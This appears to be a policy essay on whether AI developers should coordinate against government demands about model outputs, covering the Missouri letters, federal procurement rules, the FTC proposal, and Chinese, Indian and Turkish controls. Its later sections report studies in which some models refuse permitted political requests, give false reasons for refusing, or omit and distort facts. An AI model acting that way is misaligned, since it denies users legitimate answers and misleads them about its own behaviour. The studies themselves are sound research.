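# Should AI developers coordinate to resist government demands about what their models say?

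## The question and the argument for standing together

AI developers are the handful of companies that train general-purpose models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). In training a model, a developer decides much of what the model will say about politics, history and public figures, and what it will decline to say. Governments use laws, purchasing terms, investigations and private requests to press developers to change those choices. A developer that objects can resist alone or with its competitors, and whether competitors should resist together is an open question in AI governance.

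A letter from Missouri shows the problem on a small scale. In 2025 a non-profit asked six chatbots to rank the last five American presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last and one declined to answer. On 9 July the office of Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Microsoft, whose chatbot is Copilot. Bailey (2025) said that the ranking disregarded objective facts, cited Trump's record on Israel as proof, and asked for Microsoft's "voluntary compliance" with four requests. Two were questions about whether the company had designed its system to disfavor people for their politics and whether it had reason to believe the system did so in practice. The other two were for documents, including everything on the training data and design choices behind the ranking. Bailey also mentioned two things that might worry Microsoft: Missouri's consumer-protection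 statute, which his office enforces, and the federal "safe harbor", an immunity that online services have for content other people create.

Google, OpenAI and Meta received the same demand, according to *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, from the Missouri Attorney General's Office. The office was not quite consistent about which three chatbots had ranked Trump last. Its press release named ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, but its letter to Microsoft counted Copilot among the three.

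Each of the four companies could comply, refuse alone, or refuse together with the other three, which had received the same letter. Complying could mean handing over the documents or quietly adjusting the chatbot to avoid further trouble over the question. In public, the companies did none of these things. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported that no leader of an AI lab had responded by defending the company's right to free expression, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not reply. Missouri filed no lawsuit. The free-speech group FIRE is sure that the threat alone put considerable pressure on its target to revise the chatbot's answers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the answers were revised.

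In other cases, developers acted alone, either giving in to government pressure or resisting it. Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, recounts a Senate hearing at which Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, complained that Google's model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her. When told that models sometimes make things up, she said Google should then shut it down. Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law that, in xAI's view, pressures developers to alter training, instructions and outputs until their systems reflect the state's moral preferences.

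### Where a developer can change what a model says

Suppose OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to stop ranking Trump last. It could have intervened at four layers, which differ in cost, speed and reach.

The deepest place to change a model's answers is its training data. A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge amount of text, and it absorbs facts, opinions and associations as it does. OpenAI could remove some of the articles critical of Trump before the next training run. This is slow and imprecise, since nobody can say exactly which articles produce a given ranking.

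In a later stage of training, the developer shows the model examples of good replies, or has people or another model compare pairs of replies, and then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the preferred kind more likely. If the raters always preferred replies that politely declined to rank presidents, the model would learn to decline. It would probably also start refusing similar requests that nobody had complained about, such as ranking prime ministers.

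System instructions are much easier to change. The developer puts this text before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. Adding or deleting a one-sentence instruction not to rank politicians takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights.

A filter is a separate program that checks the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks or replaces whatever it flags. It could flag any question containing "president" and "antisemitism", regardless of what the model would have said.

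The Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on what Facebook, Instagram and Threads should allow, gives much the same list in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* and adds the design choices that go into the first round of training. A government can work on several layers at once. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to ensure that their training data is lawful and to prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models (Pan and Xu 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). After an enforcement campaign in 2025, China's internet regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources and written strict standards for collecting web pages, and that 360 and DeepInsight Technology had made their systems more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

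Outsiders often cannot tell which layer has changed. Asking the model doesn't help, because its account of why it refused is not a reliable explanation of its behavior, as the Oversight Board warns. For example, the US government's chatbot, which opened on America.gov on 29 September 2026, at first contradicted Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election. By 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it had stopped answering certain political questions, although it still contradicted him on other matters. The speed of the change suggests new instructions or filters, since retraining usually takes longer. People could only speculate about who made the change and why.

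The layer matters because it determines how widely a change applies. When a government objects to a post on a social network, the platform can hide it in that country and leave it up everywhere else, a practice known as geo-blocking. But a reluctance that a developer trains into a model's weights is present in every copy, and the same weights may run the developer's own chatbot, a bank's customer-service tool, a coding assistant and a creative-writing app, in every country where any of these is sold. The Oversight Board adds that a business building on the model may find it much harder to override such a restriction than to add its own. If OpenAI had retrained its model to satisfy Missouri, a student in Australia would have got the changed answer too.

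This holds for training data and later training, but much less for system instructions and filters, which a developer can vary by product or country. When the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, for instance, it supplied its own system instruction and switched off the cloud hosts' extra filters. A developer that has to obey one state's law therefore has some ability to limit the effect to that state, if it makes the change in system instructions or filters.

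### What counts as an output demand

An output demand is any formal or informal attempt by a public authority to make a developer change what its model says or refuses to say. The definition includes statutes, court orders and a senator's remark at a hearing. It also includes jawboning, in which officials use informal pressure rather than a binding order to get a private company to suppress or alter speech. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* describes officials threatening regulatory action, or threatening to withhold some benefit, until a developer changes its model to suit them.

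Bailey's letter asked Microsoft for answers and documents, and did not tell it to move Trump up the list. But he called the existing answer false, tied it to a statute he enforces, and asked Microsoft to explain the ranking. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general may not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to push companies into changing how their products rank the president. On that reading, the letter was an output demand in the form of a request for information, and the definition has to cover such letters or it will leave out much of the government pressure.

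A warrant for a user's chat history falls outside this question because it is a demand for data, which is governed by different laws and carries different dangers. A government that rewrites the instructions on its own chatbot, as may have happened at America.gov, also falls outside it because no developer is being pressured. Requiring the developer to retrain the model would be a form of pressure.

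The term "output demand" is also neutral about whether a demand is justified. In December 2025 a group of state attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies about what they called "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The Epoch Times reported that many of the same officials had warned a few weeks earlier that such outputs were driving people into mental illness. Their letter was an output demand too, and many people who deplore Bailey's letter would be glad to see companies comply with the attorneys general's demand.

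### Five ways to stand together

"Coordination" can mean anything from sharing information to leaving a market together. The table below lists five forms, from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples of what each form might have looked like if the four recipients of the Missouri letters had chosen it.

| Form of coordination | What the developers do | What it might have meant in Missouri |
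|---|---|---|
| Shared disclosure | Make known the demands they receive and how they answered | All four publish Bailey's letters and their replies in one common format |
| Joint petitioning | Argue together before courts, legislatures and agencies | All four sign one brief, or one submission to the state legislature |
| Public statements of position | Announce what each will and will not do | Each declares that it will not alter answers about politicians at an official's request |
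| Agreement to refuse | Promise one another to turn a demand down | The four pledge that none will change its ranking of presidents in response to the letters |
| Joint withdrawal or common output rule | Stop serving a customer or market together, or adopt one rule for what their models say | All four stop selling to Missouri's state agencies, or write a single rule for questions that rank politicians |

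The order follows how much of its own judgment each company gives up. Disclosure, petitioning and public statements leave a company free to change its mind, with some embarrassment. An agreement to refuse removes that freedom because the company now has an obligation to its competitors. A joint withdrawal or a common output rule goes further and affects third parties, either customers who lose a service or users who get the same answer to a question from every chatbot.

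The milder forms of coordination have some precedent. Meta, Google and X each keep a public page about government requests concerning content on their services, and shared disclosure could build on these separate pages. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics, has started to discuss AI as well. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a call at which its members and outside experts discussed the difficulties companies face when governments demand restrictions on AI content. The Global Network Initiative also advises companies to lobby jointly for laws that respect human rights. When a demand fails the tests of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, it advises them to consider how to push back or limit compliance, including through organizations like itself.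 This advice stops well short of asking competitors to make commitments to one another.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for coordinated resistance is a chain:

1. **Governments press developers over outputs.** The pressure is real and common enough to need a policy.
2. **Some of this pressure is illegitimate.** Officials sometimes go after speech they have no business controlling, or use means they have no right to use. The word "some" matters, since the argument gives no support to resisting every demand.
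3. **Courts alone do not stop it.** A company may have the law on its side and still never sue. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, made this point to Platformer about the Missouri letters: a good legal rule does little for companies whose political incentives are to appease.
4. **A developer alone tends to give way.** The one that refuses takes the whole of the official's anger, while its competitors keep their contracts and their access.
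5. **Several together would hold.** Officials find it harder to punish or replace a whole group, and each member has less reason to fear that a rival will profit from its refusal.
6. **They may lawfully act together.** Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on, and a good motive does not automatically excuse them.
7. **Doing so would not create a worse private control over speech.** Companies that can jointly turn down an attorney general can also jointly decide what their users get to read.

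If all seven premises are true, developers should coordinate to resist illegitimate government demands about what their models say. The argument fails if any premise is false. Without illegitimate pressure, there is nothing to resist, and if courts suffice or developers can stand firm alone, they don't need a coalition. A coalition that would fall apart is pointless. One that breaks antitrust law exposes its members to further government legal action, and one that ends up governing speech itself may do more harm than the demands it was formed to resist.

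The argument also needs all seven of its premises to be true. Someone who gave each a 90 percent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all seven are true at about 48 percent (0.9 to the seventh power). The premises surely are not independent, and the first is much safer than the last, so the figure only illustrates that seven plausible premises can still leave the conclusion in doubt.

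The last three premises also depend on the form of coordination. Four companies that publish the letters they receive run little antitrust risk and gain no say over one another's models. But publication binds nobody, and it is doubtful that it would have made anyone more willing to resist in Missouri. A common output rule might hold very well, but it is also the arrangement most likely to trouble an antitrust enforcer or anyone who worries about a few companies deciding what chatbots say. Someone could consistently favor the joint brief and oppose the common rule.

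## What governments ask of AI developers, and by what means

The argument for joint resistance begins with the claim that governments often press developers over what their models say, enough for developers to need a policy. Examples are easy to find, but how often it happens is much harder to establish. Officials published many of the best-known demands themselves, but a phone call from a ministry leaves no public trace, so any list of known cases probably omits many private demands.

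The Global Network Initiative sorts government interventions in AI into five types. Many of its examples concern chips, data centers or copyright, but most of the types can also affect what a model says.

Hard governance is binding law, including statutes, regulations and court orders. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are the most complete example. Soft governance consists of standards, guidelines and principles without legal force. Australia's AI ethics principles are a mild example, and the two "advisories" that India's IT ministry issued in March 2024 were more forceful. In procurement, a government uses its position as a large customer to get what it wants, as in the American order against "woke AI". Informal influence ranges from friendly persuasion to jawboning. The Biden administration used it to obtain voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and Missouri's attorney general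 used it to object to a ranking of presidents.

The remaining type is investment, where it is hard to find a real demand about what models say. The Global Network Initiative's examples are mostly of governments paying for models that the market has been slow to supply, such as India's Bhashini program for local languages and Latam-GPT, which several Latin American countries are building to reflect their region's culture. This funding affects what models can say and in which languages, but no official is telling a developer to change an answer.

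These types describe the instrument officials use, but a developer considering refusal will care more about the consequences, which are hard to predict from the instrument. For example, a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, is formally only guidance, but a company that ignores it may end up in court.

| What a refusal may bring | Cases | Who has to worry |
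|---|---|---|
| A legal penalty or a blocked service | China's generative AI rules; a Turkish court order against the chatbot Grok | Companies serving the public in that country |
| An investigation or a lawsuit | The FTC's proposed statement; the Missouri letters; India's advisories | Any company within the official's reach |
| The loss of government contracts | Executive Order 14319 and the memorandum that implements it | Companies that sell models to American federal agencies |

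### Terms for selling to the American government

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which instructs federal agencies about the large language models they buy. It targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which Trump called an existential threat to reliable AI. He gave three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, in pictures that users requested. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

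Agencies may now buy only models whose development follows two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis. It must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The developer may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

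The exception at the end makes the neutrality principle much milder than it first looks, because a developer may keep its point of view if it is open about it. Under the order, a vendor can meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), the model's specifications or its test results.

The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, and the two principles can conflict. Trump listed systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI in AI. Suppose a model tells an agency economist that systemic racism explains part of a wage gap. The developer could defend the answer as the best reading of the research, but an official could call it dogma. The order contains no method for settling the disagreement, and the official works for the government, which is the developer's customer.

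The White House budget office, which also oversees federal purchasing, filled in the details on 11 December 2025 in a memorandum numbered M-26-04. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

1. the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
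2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the scores on standard tests;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
4. a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the two principles.

None of this is burdensome, and large developers produce most of it anyway. An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, as a public chatbot might. The additional items include what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, how the system prompt handles questions open to interpretation, what kinds of output the filters block, and how the model did on bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

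Under one item on the longer list, an agency may ask a developer to disclose any modification it made to comply with regulation "from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". A company that had adjusted its model to satisfy the European Union, China or Colorado might have to tell its federal customer. People worried about government pressure on model outputs might like a disclosure rule of this kind, but this one leaves out U.S. federal demands, and the information goes to the agency instead of the public.

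Agencies enforce the requirements through their contracts. Vought told them to mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor has a reasonable period to correct the violation, and if the agency then terminates the contract, the vendor must also pay to decommission the model. Agencies must add compliance terms to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, including a way for staff to report bad outputs. Vought's memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

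Together, these steps let an agency demand changes to individual answers. An employee reports an output, the agency agrees that it violates the principles, and the vendor corrects it or risks losing the contract. Vought set no pass mark and did not define "ideological dogmas", so a vendor can't know beforehand which answers an agency will object to. The effect depends largely on how officials use this power, and little is known so far about how they have used it.

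Vought also gave vendors some leeway. He said agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can. National security systems are exempt, although he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies also need not impose the requirements on models they obtain under a free, open-source license. Many agencies buy models through resellers or inside other software, and Vought accepted that what they can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to help. He also restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order.

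How far the effects spread beyond government depends on whether a developer can satisfy an agency with a special system prompt alone, which neither text settles. If it can, the change stays inside the agency. Vought gave some support to this reading when he listed customizable system instructions among the things an agency may ask about. But the order covers how a model is *developed*, and an official could take that to include its training. It would then be cheaper for the developer to train one compliant model and sell it to everyone.

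The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, drafted a standard clause for AI purchases. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had serious objections to a revised draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). On 1 October, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had then issued the clause without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause was due to take effect on 19 October and included changes some industry groups had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). That is a modest success for joint petitioning, although the concessions may have had nothing to do with political neutrality. Some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the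 clause would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance supporting the two principles (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

All of this applies only to the government's own purchases, so a developer can avoid it by giving up the revenue from federal agencies. In the 2025 order, Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work when it isn't buying them.

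### The FTC and the rest of the market

A year later the federal government was less hesitant. A second executive order, in December 2025, directed the FTC to explain how federal law on deceptive business practices applies to state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, after its commissioners voted 2-0. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited the public to report on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The proposal covers any company that markets an AI system, whether or not the government is a customer.

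The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. To show deception, the FTC needs a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The law firm Steptoe sets out how the commission gets from there to a chatbot's politics:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. In doing so they have represented, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems produce the best output reasonably achievable.
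2. Consumers trust the systems. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time.
3. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy, unless the company has told them about some other objective.
4. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward an undisclosed objective is likely deceiving them. The FTC's example is a model that its developer has secretly trained to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".
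5. The motive makes no difference. The company may be acting on its own beliefs, giving in to public pressure or obeying a state law.

Ordinary errors, such as a court case that a model invents because of the limits of the technology, are not deception in the FTC's sense, though a developer may be deceptive if it misrepresents how often they happen. A company that does steer its model's answers can avoid deceiving users by disclosing it. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent, and a line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

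This theory has some merit, because a person who asks a factual question has an interest in knowing whether the company has rigged the answer. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) points out that people rely on these systems for financial, legal and medical matters, and treats their integrity as a question of consumer protection. The theory could even be used against political pressure. If OpenAI had quietly moved Trump up ChatGPT's ranking to placate Missouri, it would have steered a political answer toward an objective that users knew nothing about, which is the conduct the FTC describes.

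The FTC's own examples point in the other direction, though. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies could be at risk for training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. Three advocacy organizations, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), noted that the draft warns of companies pursuing "so-called 'equity'" but has no corresponding warning about the other side. They add that a future commission could use the same power against how a model treats climate science or vaccine safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank not known for supporting DEI, objects that the FTC would be deciding which views are truthful and which are deceptive.

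Public Knowledge and its partners raise a more technical objection: steering a model away from accuracy implies that an accurate, unsteered model existed first, and they deny that one did. They argue that accuracy makes sense as a standard for a program that diagnoses disease from labeled examples. But a language model after its first training only reproduces patterns in text, and the later training that makes it useful depends on people's preferences, so asking whether the model as a whole is accurate is like asking whether a search engine's ranking is accurate.

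This is a strong objection to the FTC's proposal as drafted, but it would not defeat a narrower one. A developer that trains its model to give a date for an event that it knows is false has misled people, whether or not anyone has a theory of neutral models. But the draft covers any objective that users don't expect, which could include most of a chatbot's behavior on contested subjects.

Other commenters dispute the assumption that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research. Beaudet, writing for The Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of facial recognition, where developers have to fine-tune a system before it works equally well on black and white faces. That correction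 makes the system more accurate, but some corrections to text models make them less accurate, such as those that lead a model to change the race of historical figures.

The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers tell their users and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. It is hard to say that a company broke a promise of neutral answers if it never made one, so the commission has to rely heavily on what companies have "implicitly" represented. Companies could avoid enforcement by labeling themselves as partisan, but TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues that the government may not make speakers do this, which is one of several constitutional objections to the draft.

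The draft's vagueness may matter more to a developer than the chance of losing in court. The draft does not clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives", and Arnold & Porter's lawyers think any perceived bias could become grounds for an inquiry. An inquiry is expensive for a company even if it leads to no action. Public Knowledge and its partners conclude that the draft would create the conditions for jawboning, since an official could mention it in a private conversation without having to defend it before a judge. They distinguish the draft from the purchasing rules, saying the government may well be entitled to choose what it buys but has no right to impose the same preferences on everyone else's chatbot.

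Comments on the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and by early December the commission had apparently neither adopted nor withdrawn it. Adoption would tell companies how the FTC intends to read Section 5, which already binds them, but would not create a new rule. The proposal can affect companies before it is final. Steptoe was already advising them to compare their public claims about accuracy with what their models are designed to do, and to document their decisions about steering.

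### Requests with a threat attached

In July 2025, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey sent letters that used consumer-protection law to challenge a chatbot's political answers, a year before the FTC put forward the same theory. The letters were not binding, but he had the power to enforce the statute he mentioned.

Bailey's case was weaker than the FTC's in one respect. The FTC's main example concerns a distorted answer to a factual question, whereas ranking presidents from best to worst is a matter of judgment. A chatbot can defend its ranking well or badly, but there is no official ranking to check it against. Bailey, a Republican, wrote as though there were one, and as though a Republican president's low place showed that the companies had departed from it. His request for documents was also a burden in itself, because even a company that intends to keep its answer has to pay lawyers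 to go through its training records. The company may decide that it would have spent less if its chatbot had declined to rank politicians.

India's government went further and then partly retreated. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, publicly said the answer violated Indian law. On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to make sure their models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done.

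Start-ups and investors protested. Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, and on 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement. The new version required companies to label unreliable models as such and kept the language on bias and elections.

Both documents had doubtful legal status, since a ministry can't create a licensing system by issuing an advisory. But the ministry warned of prosecution for non-compliance, and it relied on the rules that platforms must follow to keep their immunity for what users post. Bailey raised a similar immunity, the federal safe harbor, with Microsoft. In both cases, officials didn't need a new law because they could base the threat on one that the companies already had reason to fear.

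It is unclear whether the ministry's pressure worked. On 12 March, between the two advisories, Google announced that it was restricting the questions about elections that Gemini would answer in India. The company had already said in December 2023 that it would restrict election questions on its chatbot ahead of the American vote, and it applied the policy in other countries as well, so the restriction in India may not have been a concession. The ministry may still have led Google to adopt the policy sooner and keep it longer. According to the Global Network Initiative, India continues to regulate AI under its existing rules while it considers whether to write dedicated ones.

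### Orders that bind

China's government makes its demands through explicit rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and lists what a model may not generate, including content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the output as if it were the producer. The Global Network Initiative describes this as strict liability, meaning the authorities need not show that the company was at fault. A provider that discovers illegal content must correct the model and report to the regulator. Officials can suspend the service of a company that refuses.

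In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before launch. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set numerical thresholds for the government's political requirements. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also keep two other banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from the first and no more than 5 percent of those sampled from the second. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

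The limit on refusals means a developer can't pass by having its model fall silent whenever China comes up, because the questions the model has to answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. The model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. Filters alone are poorly suited to that, so the requirement pushes developers to address it in training. The requirement is also much clearer than anything in the American purchasing rules, because a Chinese developer knows the score it needs, while a vendor to a federal agency has to guess what an official will regard as dogma.

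These rules have the most legal force of any government demands on AI developers, but they have little direct effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. They bind Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are the least able to resist together. It is hard to imagine those companies openly agreeing to defy the regulator.

In a smaller case, Turkey acted through its courts and prosecutors. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some posts by xAI's chatbot, Grok, in the country's first such order against an AI tool's output. Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and the founder of the republic, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, in replies to users. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and prosecutors opened an investigation.

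The court blocked individual Grok replies without ordering xAI to retrain the model or shutting the chatbot down. xAI was changing Grok that week anyway, because it had also been praising Hitler and drawing complaints from far beyond Turkey, so nobody can say how much the Turkish order contributed. The court could block individual replies because Grok posts them publicly on X, each with its own address, and Turkish judges have long experience of blocking such posts. An answer in a private ChatGPT window has no such address, so to suppress it a government would have to block the whole service, as the Global Network Initiative reports that Turkey, Russia and China have done with some AI tools, or get the developer to change the model.

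## Whether models already follow governments' speech restrictions

Governments' private demands leave little public evidence, so several groups of researchers have looked for government influence in models' answers. If models refuse to criticize governments that punish criticism, those governments may already be getting what they want from developers. Researchers have found such refusals several times, but it is much less clear that governments caused them.

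### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Oversight Board gave seven requests to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. (Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the research.) Two requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

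The Board made each request about four targets in each of ten jurisdictions: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board made every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses. It counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal.

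On average, the models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten jurisdictions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27. Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models refused 41 percent of the opinion questions about each group and more than 90 percent of the requests involving violence.

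The averages hide large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks that the Board states for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
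| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini models, so Gemini 3 Pro's reluctance probably did not come from a rule that Google applies to all its products. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often, but about equally for both groups.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it protects speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places. (The Board's Taiwan figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models don't match its own text, apparently because someone mixed up the row labels, but its Claude figures do.) Taiwanese law can't explain the high refusal rate, but a model might behave this way if it had learned to be wary of anything touching on China.

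The reasons models gave for refusing were often false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and sometimes cited a general practice of not criticizing political leaders. Yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

When the models answered the opinion questions, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, mainly because of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, mainly because of Llama and the two DeepSeek models. Their answers on whether a government had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two groups of governments.

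Llama's answers never described a restrictive government as deserving support, but they advised against protesting in all five restrictive jurisdictions. A model that had simply absorbed those governments' views would presumably have praised them too. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12 percent of the 145 that did so in permissive jurisdictions. DeepSeek's models are the exception on China. V3 favored the authorities in all 60 of its answers, and R1 did in 84 percent of its 56. R1 favored the Turkish authorities only 2 percent of the time, so it doesn't defer to governments in general.

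### What a count of refusals misses

A model can also restrict what users learn while appearing to answer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call an outright refusal "hard censorship" and the silent omission of something important "soft censorship". Neither term assumes that anyone intended the result. They examined how 14 models from the US, China, Russia, France and Israel described 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported.

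The researchers used the other models' answers as the standard for what an answer ought to mention. If at least 80 percent of the models associated a politician with war crimes, for example, and one model didn't, they counted that as an omission.

Refusals made up only 3.3 percent of 156,486 responses, but they often concerned people from the developer's own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about Russian-born figures, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out much information about them. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. No American law requires these refusals. Google had chosen to keep its chatbot away from election questions, and similar caution may explain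 them, so a model's refusals about people from its developer's country don't prove government pressure.

The findings on omissions are weaker. In the English-language test on crimes, the models reached the 80 percent agreement threshold for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures. Most of the panel was Western, and models that write short answers tend to omit more information of every kind.

Refusals may also become a worse measure of censorship over time. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested three generations of one model family on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while the answers' slant toward the party's account rose to its highest level. Anyone counting only refusals would have concluded that the newest model was the least censored. The slant scores are rough, because they came from a single AI judge.

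The same problem would arise in Missouri. If a company had moved Trump from last place to third to placate the attorney general, its chatbot would still have answered the question, so its refusal rate would have stayed the same.

### Where the pattern could come from

The evidence of government influence is strongest for Chinese models, whose developers work under explicit rules. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the other five refused less than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were wrong and hid the truth. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

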